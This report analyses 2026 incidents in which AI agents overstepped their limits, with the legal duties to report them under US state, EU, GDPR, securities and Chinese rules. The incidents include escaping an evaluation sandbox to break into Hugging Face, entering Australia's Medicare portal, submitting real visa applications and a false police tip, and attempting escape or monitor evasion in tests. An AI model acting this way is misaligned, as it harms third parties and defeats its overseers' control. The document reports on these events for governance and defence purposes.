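OpenAI blocked ExploitGym completely on 20 July, and by 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model mainly responsible for the attack. It removed from that environment the software service that the agents had misused. It now requires two separate layers of network isolation for high-risk work, so that one flaw should not be enough to let a model out. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also requires monitoring of models' reasoning during evaluations and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) whenever a model has tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

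OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. But the company had improved the monitor using what it learned from this incident, so the result is weaker evidence of how the monitor would handle a different one. Several other repairs were still under way in August, including a system to shut down evaluations if nobody answers an alert. In late September OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models until it had more safeguards.

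In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), Anthropic acknowledges that its earlier security drive had not covered evaluations, especially those run by third parties. That drive had moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Anthropic has since added a live monitor that blocks a suspicious action, ends the task and alerts a person. When it checked its own test environments, it found various faults that models had exploited, though none had led to a break-in elsewhere. It resumed third-party evaluations once the new practices for partners were in place.

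Anthropic also gave METR broader terms than OpenAI did. METR's initial agreement runs for eight weeks, covers transcripts beyond the dates of the incidents, and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information. Anthropic's pre-release tests now include a faulty exercise with no permitted solution. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, reports that the documentation for Mythos 5.2, a later model, has a section on how readily the model publishes harmful content to public software registries.

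### Tens of thousands of incidents

Reviews like these explain how OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers came to be investigating tens of thousands of incidents in September. *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) attributes the figure to unnamed sources. The count covers any step by a frontier model that an outside evaluator would consider problematic, such as getting round a safeguard, leaving a test environment or trying to avoid a monitor.

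The count includes both internal tests and real-world events, and both failed and successful attempts, so it is not the number of break-ins. Some cases come from tests in which staff were trying to make the model misbehave. Most are not known to have caused harm outside the labs, but the count presumably also includes a few real intrusions, along with contacts such as the one with an Australian Medicare statistics portal.

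The number of tests alone could produce a total of this size. Anthropic reported that Opus 5.5 tried to escape in 1.5 per cent of runs where escaping was the only way to complete the task. At that rate, a million such runs would produce 15,000 incidents, even if every attempt failed.

The Decoder reported that METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's findings. To be useful, the logs would have to record whether staff had provoked the behaviour, whether it succeeded and whether it reached anyone else's systems. An outsider could then separate the handful of cases like the Hugging Face incident from thousands of failed attempts inside a sealed test.

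## Which breaches the law requires a lab to report, and by when

Most of the incidents that labs were reviewing in September 2026 probably created no legal duty to report. The state laws on frontier AI have such high reporting thresholds that a lab could lose the weights of its best model and still not have to tell California. But a breach that those laws don't cover may fall under rules for companies generally, because it exposes personal data or matters to shareholders, and some of those rules have much shorter deadlines.

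### Classifying a breach

The incident team first has to establish the facts on which the legal definitions depend: whether anyone opened, altered or copied a model's weights; whether a model acted without permission and tried to hide it; whether anybody is hurt or about to be; and whose personal details the intruder saw and where those people live. Hardly any reporting deadline depends on how the intruder got in, although that matters a great deal for the repair.

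Next, the team has to work out when each reporting period began. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, gives a lab 15 days from "discovering" an incident but doesn't define discovery. A lab might argue that it discovers an incident only when its lawyers conclude that the event meets the definition. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, leaves less room for that argument. Its 72 hours begin when the lab learns enough to support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so the lab can't gain time by delaying its decision. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* starts its 72 hours from a determination or a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so a careful lab would count from whichever comes first.

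Suppose an alarm goes off on Monday morning, the team has good reason to believe by 6 p.m. that a reportable incident has occurred, and the lawyers confirm it at noon on Thursday. The Illinois deadline is 6 p.m. that Thursday, six hours after the lawyers confirm the incident. California's 15 days run from Monday or Thursday, depending on what "discovering" means. The team should therefore record when it learned each important fact.

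The lab then checks the event against each law separately and records its reasons, including those for deciding that a law doesn't apply. New facts may change the answer a week later, and someone will need to know which assumption was wrong.

The first notice can be short, because all three states let a developer file an amended report later. Under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, signatories should update the authorities on an unresolved incident at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The lab needs to keep the evidence for these later reports. According to a recital in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an unofficial copy of part of the Code, the relevant information is often scattered and may be lost or overwritten before a company realises that an incident is serious.

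Under the same recital, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, cautions that it is not yet clear whether this will hold in practice. A lab can reduce the risk of its report being treated as an admission by separating what it knows from what it suspects.

### The rules side by side

The table covers the AI laws first, then the more general rules.

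| Rule | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Required content | Penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery | Date, why it qualifies, short description, whether it involved internal use of a model | Up to $1 million per violation; large developers only | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Same definition | AI office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | Same as California | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation; large developers only | January 2027 |
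| Illinois SB 315 | Same definition | State emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours from reasonable belief | Date, why it qualifies, short description | Same as New York | January 2027 |
| 24-hour rule in all three states | Critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | Police or another suitable authority | 24 hours from discovering the risk | Not specified | As for each state | As for each state |
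| EU AI Act, Article 55, and Code of Practice | Serious incident | European AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Act: without undue delay. Code: 2, 5, 10 or 15 days from learning of the model's involvement | Dates, harm, chain of events, model, evidence, response | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Duty August 2025; fines August 2026 |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Personal-data breach, unless unlikely to put people at risk | Data protection authority; also the people affected if the risk is high | Authority: 72 hours from awareness. People: without undue delay | Nature of the breach, people and records affected, likely consequences, response | Up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | May 2018 |
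| California data-breach law | Intruder obtains certain unencrypted data, such as Social Security numbers | Affected residents; attorney general if there are more than 500 | Residents: 30 days from discovery. Attorney general: 15 days after that notice | What happened, which data, whom to contact | Claims for damages | 30-day limit since January 2026 |
| US critical-infrastructure law (CIRCIA) | Substantial cyber incident, or a ransom payment | CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours after a payment | Set by CISA's rule | Subpoena, then court action | Once CISA's final rule takes effect |
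| US securities rules, Form 8-K | Material cybersecurity incident at a listed company | The public, through a filing | 4 business days from deciding that it is material | Nature, scope, timing, effect on the company | Enforcement by the securities regulator | December 2023 |
| China's incident-reporting measures | "Relatively major" incident, or worse, on a network in China | Provincial cyberspace office; sector regulator and police for critical infrastructure | 4 hours; 1 hour for critical infrastructure | System, time, type, effects, response | Fines under the Cybersecurity Law | November 2025 |

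### What counts as a critical safety incident

California, New York and Illinois use the same definition, which covers four kinds of event:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, modifies them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or bodily injury results.
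- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

The law defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commit a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight; or escape the control of its developer or user.

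The first item in the definition covers stolen weights only if somebody is physically hurt as a result. The financial loss alone wouldn't bring an ordinary theft under the catastrophic-risk item either, even if the weights were worth $2 billion, because the model itself hasn't done any of the three things. A model that copied its own weights out might be different. The laws count intangible property, so a lab could conceivably lose more than $1 billion of it to a model that escaped its control. A fall in the value of the company's shares doesn't count as a loss. It's unclear whether the copying itself would count, because the lab would still have its own copy of the weights.

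An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act went further, listing theft, unauthorised access and escape of model weights among its safety incidents, according to the National Law Review. The governor signed an amendment on 27 March 2026 that aligned several definitions with California's but kept a 72-hour reporting deadline, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The new AI office may consider additional reporting requirements, so the duty could expand without new legislation.

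SB 53 also contains a wider definition that includes a theft of weights if it causes damage to or loss of property. But that definition applies only to the chapter on whistleblowers, where it helps determine which employees are protected, and it doesn't require the company to report anything.

The 24-hour rule has a similar gap. It applies when "a critical safety incident" poses an imminent danger, so the event must already meet the definition. If a lab learns that thieves plan to use its stolen model in an attack tomorrow, nobody has been hurt yet. On a literal reading, the theft isn't a critical safety incident and the 24-hour deadline doesn't apply, though any sensible lab would still call the police.

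If the 24-hour rule applies, the lab should also file the ordinary 15-day report with the state, because the 24-hour notice may go to a police force that doesn't pass it on. SB 53 makes the 15-day duty "subject to" the 24-hour rule but doesn't clearly say that one notice replaces the other.

SB 53's reporting duties apply to every frontier developer, meaning a company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The law's fines apply only to large frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million, so a smaller one that fails to report faces no fine under SB 53.

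Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026). The law's section on incident reports has no delayed start, so it applies from 1 January 2027, the effective date given in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The requirements for large developers to publish a safety framework and get an outside audit don't take effect until January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

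All three laws let the state accept a federal reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least roughly as strict. In New York, a lab using this option would still have to send the state copies of its federal incident reports.

### What counts as a serious incident in the EU

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Article 3 defines a serious incident as one that leads to death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This definition is much broader than the American one, since serious harm to one person is enough, but it doesn't list theft of model weights.

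The Code of Practice fills that gap for companies that have signed its safety and security chapter. Signatories commit to reporting serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", as the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* summarises Commitment 9. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) points out that the deadline depends on the type of incident, and that a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to trigger it. Measure 9.3 of the Code sets these limits for the first report:

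| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration of weights and cyberattacks | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The Code therefore treats the copying of weights as reportable even if no one is hurt, whether a thief takes them or the model copies itself out. Labs have longer to report a death than a stolen model, perhaps because it can take longer to work out what part a model played in a death.

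A company that hasn't signed the Code, such as Meta, might argue that a theft of model weights with no further harm isn't a serious incident under the Act. The AI Office could reply that losing the weights is itself serious harm to property. Signing the Code removes most of that uncertainty, though following it isn't conclusive proof that a company has obeyed the Act. The European Commission published a form that labs can use for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

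These deadlines are separate from those in Article 73 of the Act, which covers high-risk AI systems, such as some that employers use in hiring. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* lists a general limit of 15 days, 10 days if someone may have died and two days for widespread infringements. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* notes that the Commission's draft guidance on what counts as a serious incident covers only Article 73, so it doesn't settle whether a lab's loss of its model weights would count as one.

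### Rules that apply beyond AI

The GDPR will probably apply to a lab more often than any AI law. A breach of personal data includes unauthorised access as well as theft, and a work email address can be personal data. European regulators treat a company as aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data. The company can send the details in stages. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to extend the deadline from 72 to 96 hours and limit the duty to report to high-risk breaches, so a lab will need to check which version applies.

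Every US state has its own law on data breaches. California's covers a narrower range of information than the GDPR. It covers a name with a driving-licence number, or an email address with its password, but not a name with only a work email address.

CIRCIA, the 2022 US critical-infrastructure law, doesn't require companies to report incidents until CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA published a draft in April 2024 and later moved its target for the final version from October 2025 to May 2026. A lab would need to check the rule's current status before relying on any CIRCIA deadline. The draft covered most companies above small-business size in 16 sectors, including information technology, so it would probably have included the large labs. Its definition of a substantial incident included a serious loss of confidentiality and some intrusions through suppliers.

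Companies listed in the United States must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, which roughly means that a reasonable investor would consider it important. They must make that decision without unreasonable delay. The US attorney general can postpone the filing if publication would seriously threaten national security or public safety. Alphabet and Meta already have this duty, and Anthropic, which filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, would have it after listing.

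China's deadlines are the shortest. Its rules apply to companies that run networks in China, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, and largely leave out US labs that offer no services there. Companies have four hours to report a "relatively major" incident, such as one that exposes the personal data of more than a million people or causes direct losses above 5 million yuan (about $700,000). The theft of a frontier model might well exceed the second threshold, although a lab could dispute how much it loses when someone copies a file. Companies have to report an incident before investigating it, because four hours is hardly enough time to find out what an intruder took.

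### Three breaches, worked through

| Rule | Weights copied, nobody hurt | Lab's agent enters another company's systems | Supplier breach exposes staff and customer contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| State AI laws | No report | Arguable | No report |
| EU Code | Within 5 days | Within 5 days, if the breach is serious | Probably no report |
| GDPR | Only if the intruder also took personal data | The other company may have to report; the lab's own duty is unclear | Within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk |
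| California data-breach law | Only if certain personal data went too | The other company may have to notify people | Only for certain data, such as licence numbers |
| CIRCIA, under the draft rule | Probably | Depends on the damage to each company's systems | Possibly |
| US securities rules | Probably, if the lab is listed | Only if the incident also affects the lab's own systems and is material | Probably not material |
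| China's measures, for a lab there | Probably, if the loss counts | Depends on the damage | Only if the leak is very large |

In the first example, a theft, staff at a US-listed lab that has signed the EU Code notice an unusual transfer on Monday 1 March 2027. At noon on Wednesday they learn that someone has copied the weights of the lab's best model.

The lab doesn't have to report the theft to New York, Illinois or California, since nobody has been hurt. Its first report to the European AI Office is due by Monday 8 March. If its managers decide on Thursday 4 March that the theft is material, they have to tell investors by Wednesday 10 March, unless the US attorney general allows a delay. If the intruder also copied European users' chat logs, and the lab learned this on Wednesday at noon, it has to notify the data protection authority by noon on Saturday. Some lawyers might also argue that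 the weights contain personal data, because European regulators have said that a model trained on such data isn't always anonymous.

Investors and EU regulators would therefore learn of the theft, but the lab wouldn't have to report it to the state offices that receive reports of AI incidents. If the lab were unlisted and hadn't signed the Code, and CIRCIA's rule weren't yet in effect, it might not have to tell anyone in the US government.

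If someone used the stolen model months later in an attack that injured a person, the theft would then become a critical safety incident. The lab would have 72 hours to tell New York and Illinois, starting when it had good reason to believe that the injury resulted from the theft. The lab might never learn of the connection, because a stolen copy runs on someone else's computers and sends it no logs.

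A breach at a supplier can fall under the GDPR but not the state AI laws. Suppose an intruder enters the sales and personnel software a lab rents, as Cathedral did at Anthropic. The state AI laws don't apply because the intrusion didn't involve model misbehavior or access to the weights. The GDPR applies if the lab falls under it and the records include personal data it covers. The supplier then has to tell the lab without undue delay, and the lab has 72 hours to tell the authority. Under European guidance, the 72 hours generally start when the supplier informs the lab, but if the lab detects the intrusion first, it shouldn't wait for the supplier.

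The lab doesn't have to report the breach if it is unlikely to put anyone at risk. That might be true if the intruders took a list of business phone numbers, but it would be hard to argue if they took details of salaries or job offers. In California, the lab would have to notify people only if the files held certain data, such as the driving-licence numbers that intruders took from Uber in the Fireworks breach.

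When a lab's agent gets into another company's systems, each company may have its own reporting duties. The victim may need to report a loss of personal data, but it can't do so until it knows about the loss. Two of the organisations whose systems Anthropic's models entered noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. If their data had fallen under the GDPR, that message would normally have started the 72-hour deadline for reporting the breach. A lab that contacts a victim should therefore state what its agent read, and when, rather than just offer a call.

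The Code lists cyberattacks alongside theft of weights, so a signatory should report a serious break-in to the AI Office within five days of learning that its model was involved. This duty appears to cover tests as well, because the Code's recitals include development before a model reaches the market. A lab could object that the Act regulates only models on the EU market and so doesn't cover an unreleased research model. The objection is weaker if a released model was also involved.

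### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face incident?

State law arguably did not require OpenAI to report the July incident in which its agents broke out of a test and into another company's live systems, according to Arnold and Llerena (2026) in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a legal analysis for the Institute for Law & AI. SB 53 was the only one of the three state laws in force at the time. Nobody died or was physically injured, and the known damage was far below $1 billion. The only remaining ground for mandatory reporting is the item about a model that deceives its developer, which applies only if every element is met.

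The first element is deception. Arnold and Llerena think the agents may have deceived OpenAI, since they got around its restrictions and tried to complete its evaluation with stolen information. But the agents may just have used every available means of solving the task. When Arnold and Llerena's analysis appeared, the public didn't know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR later concluded that the agents seemed to have carried out the attack mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers, which somewhat weakens the case for deception. Getting past a barrier isn't deceptive in itself, so a regulator would need to check the agents' logs, which OpenAI has, for concealment or false statements.

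The deception against the developer also has to occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. This evaluation measured skill at hacking a permitted target, although OpenAI could point out that it had told the agents to break into systems and had switched off safeguards so that they could. Arnold and Llerena consider this element arguably met, and it looks like the easiest of the three to satisfy.

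They see the increase in catastrophic risk as the hardest element to prove. Most improvements in AI make a future disaster somewhat more likely, and an intrusion with little financial damage and no injuries falls far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. If every demonstration of greater skill counted, the word "materially" would exclude very little.

There is also a good argument that the incident was reportable. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes unsupervised cyberattacks and escape from a developer's control, and this incident involved both. The wording requires evidence of increased risk, so the small amount of actual damage doesn't settle whether it was reportable. The legislature said it wanted timely reports so that the government could respond if dangerous capabilities emerged, and courts must interpret the law liberally in line with its purposes. OpenAI also stopped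 all training and use of the research model mainly responsible, which a regulator could cite as evidence that the company took the risk seriously.

That argument probably meets the risk element, or comes close. It does less to prove deception, and a court would need evidence of deception even if it read the law liberally. OpenAI's lawyers could reasonably have concluded that no report was due. They could have advised the company to file one anyway, since the form requires only four pieces of information and the report is exempt from California's public-records law.

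If SB 53 did apply, and OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, when it connected its agents to the attack, the report was due by 4 August. OpenAI had already made the incident public by then. A report would have been much more useful after 27 June, when staff traced suspicious activity to the evaluation. Under New York's 72-hour rule, a report about that activity would have been due by 30 June, 11 days before the attack on Hugging Face. But the agents had not yet broken into another company, so it would have been even harder to show that the activity materially increased catastrophic risk.

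Even a compulsory report might have revealed little. Arnold and Llerena list details that the form wouldn't necessarily capture, such as how difficult the test environment was to escape, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether it had seen similar incidents before. California may have learned some of this from other filings. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, usually every three months. Those summaries are also confidential, so outsiders can't tell what the state knew unless the state or OpenAI discloses it.

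## Notifying governments when the law does not settle it

When a lab's lawyers conclude that the law doesn't require a report, the lab still has to decide whether to tell anyone. This decision is hardest when an intruder may be working for a foreign state, or when the lab's own model has gained access to a public body's systems. There were few precedents for either before 2026, but there are now several, and in most of them someone complained that the lab took too long to disclose the incident.

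### OpenAI's decision in 2023

Early in 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messages and copied details from employees' discussions of the company's technology. Executives told the staff in April 2023 and informed the board, but they did not tell the public, the FBI or any other law enforcement agency. The New York Times revealed the breach in July 2024.

According to the newspaper's sources, the executives kept the breach from the public because the intruder had taken no information about customers or partners. They didn't consider it a threat to national security because they believed the intruder was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government.

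The first reason would matter under a data-breach law, but it has little to do with national security. A foreign state would probably rather have the technical discussions than the customer list. The second reason was a belief about who the intruder was, which a company can rarely establish alone. The FBI might have seen the same methods elsewhere, and asking would have taken OpenAI little effort. In the executives' favour, the intruder did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models, and no law clearly required a report.

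By contrast, OpenAI went to the FBI about the hidden recorder in 2026. The FBI made an arrest nine days after staff found the device. The decision to go to the FBI was easier because the company had a suspect on camera.

### Models in public systems

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service and opened files that weren't public. The portal holds aggregate figures on health spending and drug subsidies, and the government said the agent had accessed no personal information. OpenAI learned of the incident in August and told the government on 10 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made it public on 24 September after a phone call with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and said the company had taken too long, Associated Press reported.

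Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, puts the delay between the incident and OpenAI telling Australia at 84 days. OpenAI took at least 44 of those days to find the incident, and then between 10 and 40 more to tell Australia. The delay after discovery is harder to excuse because OpenAI controlled all of it.

Anthropic's cases were less intrusive and owed more to confusion. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that an Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa application. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real application on the State Department's website and submitted that instead. It did this once in May and 19 times in August. The applications were incomplete, and the department processed none of them.

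In the other case, Anthropic had set an older model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July the model filled in a form on a website about unsolved murders in Philadelphia, indicating that it might have information about one of them. The tip was marked as spam, and the Associated Press reported that it was never passed on to the police. Anthropic discovered the incident in late September and told the police in early October, who criticised a delay of roughly two months.

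Neither case was a hack. The visa form was open to anyone, and the State Department said nobody had compromised its systems. If the first question in a lab's incident procedure is whether there was an intrusion, staff could answer no and stop there. A better question is whether the lab's model did something to another organisation without that organisation's consent.

Sometimes an outsider finds the incident first. Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI, told the Canadian government on 28 September that AI agents had tried to break into the website of Library and Archives Canada. Transluce couldn't confidently link the attempts to OpenAI, although they resembled activity it had attributed to the company's agents. OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings.

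| Event | When it happened | When the lab found out | Notice to the affected body | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder reads OpenAI's internal messages | Early 2023 | By April 2023 | Staff and board in April 2023; no notice to law enforcement | July 2024, by The New York Times |
| OpenAI's agents enter Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | 20 July, after earlier alerts | 20 July | 21 July; Hugging Face had announced an intrusion on 16 July |
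| Anthropic's models enter three organisations | From April 2026 | By 24 July | 27 July for two; Anthropic had not reached the third by 30 July | 30 July |
| Google's model enters three companies | May 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | 18 September, after a newspaper's inquiry |
| OpenAI's agent enters the Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | August | 10 September | 24 September, by Australia's prime minister |
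| Agents try to enter the Canadian archive's website | 28 May and 9 June 2026 | Unclear; OpenAI has not confirmed the agents were its own | 28 September, from Transluce | 28 September, by Transluce |
| Anthropic's model submits visa applications | May and August 2026 | Late September | 8 October | 9 October |
| Anthropic's model submits a false police tip | 18 July 2026 | Late September | Early October | 9 October |

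In the 2026 cases with known dates, the labs generally took longer to notice an incident than to report it. A 72-hour limit from discovery would have brought the Medicare notice forward by one to about five weeks. If OpenAI had noticed the agent on the day of the incident, it could have told Australia at least six weeks earlier, even if it had then taken just as long to report it. Better monitoring would have saved more time than faster notification, although governments have complained mostly about late notification.

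### The first call

The lab should usually tell the affected organisation first, because only that organisation can check its own logs, change its passwords and decide whether to take a system offline. If the organisation is a public body, the lab should tell its security staff and the country's cybersecurity agency at the same time, since a message to a general inbox may go unread.

The order changes when the lab itself is the victim and suspects a foreign state. It should then speak to law enforcement before it warns many staff or suppliers, because the intruder may be reading the lab's messages. It should make contact by phone or from an account on a separate system.

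A lab will be tempted to wait until it understands what happened. Anthropic's experience is a good argument against that, because in September it had to withdraw much of the explanation it had published in July. If a considered account can be so wrong, a lab may as well leave causes out of the first notice and send what the victim can use. For a case like the Medicare one, an invented example might read:

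> On 18 June an AI system under our control opened files on your statistics portal without permission. We found this in our logs this morning. We have attached the times, network addresses and file names. We don't yet know whether it also entered your other systems. We have stopped the activity. Please keep all logs from 1 June onwards. We will write again at noon tomorrow, even if we have learned nothing more.

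The message doesn't claim that no harm was done, because the victim can judge that better. It also leaves out why the lab's controls failed. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff or prosecutor could use a candid report against the company, since it may describe what engineers knew and which safeguards fell short. The victim doesn't need most of that information on the first day, so legal risk is a poor reason to delay a notice like this one.

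Labs also need a threshold for sending notices, or they would have to write to every website their agents visit. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that OpenAI had sent notices to 100 outside organisations by 30 September. It sent them where a model had got past someone's security controls, might have made an online service less available, or had otherwise harmed a third party's website or service. The last category is usefully broad because it can cover harms such as a false tip to the police, which gets past no security control but can waste a detective's time.

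An American lab should hold itself to the same deadline for notifying victims abroad as for domestic ones. Victims abroad are easier to put off, because they have less influence over the lab and it may not know whom to call. The lab can ask its own government to help find the right contact, but it shouldn't delay the notice while it waits for that help. If it isn't sure that the agents were its own, as in the Canadian case, it can still tell the victim that it is checking and ask them to keep their logs.

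The lab also has to decide when to go public. It makes sense to agree a date with the victim, and to wait until the victim has closed any weakness that someone else could use. A long wait is risky because people may first hear of the case from someone else. OpenAI notified Australia two weeks before the prime minister announced the case, and many people first heard of it from the prime minister, who was criticising the company. Anthropic published one day after telling the State Department. In July it had published before it reached one of its three victims, which seems defensible because it didn't name any of them and the warning could help others check their own systems.

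### What Washington had arranged by September

The US government had two arrangements with the labs before October, and neither gave them a clear procedure for reporting incidents.

The first was a voluntary framework for testing advanced models before release, based on an executive order from June. The White House showed companies the final version at a meeting in early August but did not let them photograph or scan it, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines*. The framework had no process for publicly reporting incidents that a model causes before its release, although the Hugging Face attack, which was such an incident, had happened weeks earlier. Sources told Axios that the framework also left open how companies should engage the government and which models it covered.

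The second was the White House Accord of 29 September, which Trump and six companies signed. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary and says it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for advanced AI.) Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, circulated a preliminary version before the companies met Trump, according to reporting that Duball cites. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said afterwards that the companies would have to make the commitments more specific.

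An auditor who can see a lab's logs might well find incidents that the lab has missed, so the Accord could lead to more notifications. But it was not really a reporting system, and Trump called it only "morally binding".

### "Not optional"

Trump had set up a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. On 9 October Anthropic told the Force about the incidents it had found in late September. The Force's leaders responded with a public statement to the whole industry, saying that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm, and that this process "is not optional".

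Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) printed the full statement in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* and noted that it doesn't make clear how the government would enforce the demand or punish a company that ignored it. The statement cites no statute. It calls notification "a critical national security obligation" and mentions a memorandum of understanding with the labs, presumably the Accord. That agreement is nonbinding, and companies that didn't sign it made no promises under it.

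A group of presidential advisers can't create a legal duty by issuing a statement. Congress could pass a reporting law, or an agency could make a rule under powers it already has. CISA's unfinished rule on critical infrastructure comes closest to such a duty, but it would cover only substantial cyber incidents. 20 unprocessed visa forms would almost certainly not qualify.

Some other existing laws let the government act in certain cases, but they don't create a general duty to report. Lying to a federal agency is a crime only if the person does it knowingly, which is hard to show when a model has filled in a form that nobody told it to submit. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, so it might have a case against a lab that publicly promised prompt notice and then hid an incident.

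A lab would still be unwise to ignore the demand. The government is a large customer for AI, controls exports of advanced chips, and can open investigations. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, helps lead the Force. An open quarrel with those officials might do more damage than a fine to a company that had just decided to sell shares to the public, as Anthropic had.

The demand is also vague. "Incidents involving their models" could cover an agent breaking into a bank or a customer getting a chatbot to swear. "Immediately" might count from the event, from the first alert or from the moment the lab understood the alert. The statement doesn't give companies a reporting form or an address to send reports to.

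### October to December

The Force held its first formal meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. It asked Emil Michael, an undersecretary at the Pentagon, to build a system for labs to give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. According to a Bloomberg report cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the Force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

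The next day, the federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published a more precise document, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set. The incident counts whether or not it affects anyone outside the lab. If an attacker tricks the agent into an action, for example with instructions hidden on a web page, the agencies treat the action as instructed, so it isn't a control incident. A near miss is an event that creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

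This definition seems to cover the visa applications well, which makes it an improvement on definitions that depend on a break-in or an injury. The government's most detailed advice on reporting was voluntary, though it came a week after the Force had called notification compulsory. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, companies should meet any legal duties they have, including any to CISA, voluntarily share control incidents and near misses with centres at NIST and the NSA, and, where appropriate, tell the public as early as feasible.

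Parnes, a co-founder of a security company, argues that the document leaves victims dangerously exposed. That is a little harsh, since one of its ten practices is to coordinate with affected parties and another is to set up a channel for outsiders to report problems. But the practices are voluntary, so victims can't enforce them, and a victim that hasn't noticed an intrusion can't report it.

On 5 November the Justice Department announced a task force of its own to coordinate criminal and civil enforcement involving AI. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* explains that the task force will also set priorities, develop guidance on prosecutions and act as the department's contact with the Force. The task force organises the use of existing law and adds no duty to report.

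A week later the Force met again, and Michael described progress on national reporting standards. The officials also discussed how to get critical infrastructure operators to disclose weaknesses and attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. The Egyptian newspaper Shorouk, relaying Bloomberg, reported a broader proposal that included AI companies. An unnamed official said the Force's members had urged agencies to limit liability for cyber incidents for 12 months, with a possible extension, because the old standards might discourage companies from sharing important information.

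This may well produce more reports than the October statement did. A lab's lawyers are less likely to object to a notice if the recipient has promised not to use it against the company. But federal agencies can't waive a state's claims, and California sued OpenAI that same month. Unless Congress overrides state law or the states offer similar protection, a lab that reports to the federal government may still have to defend the contents of its report in state court.

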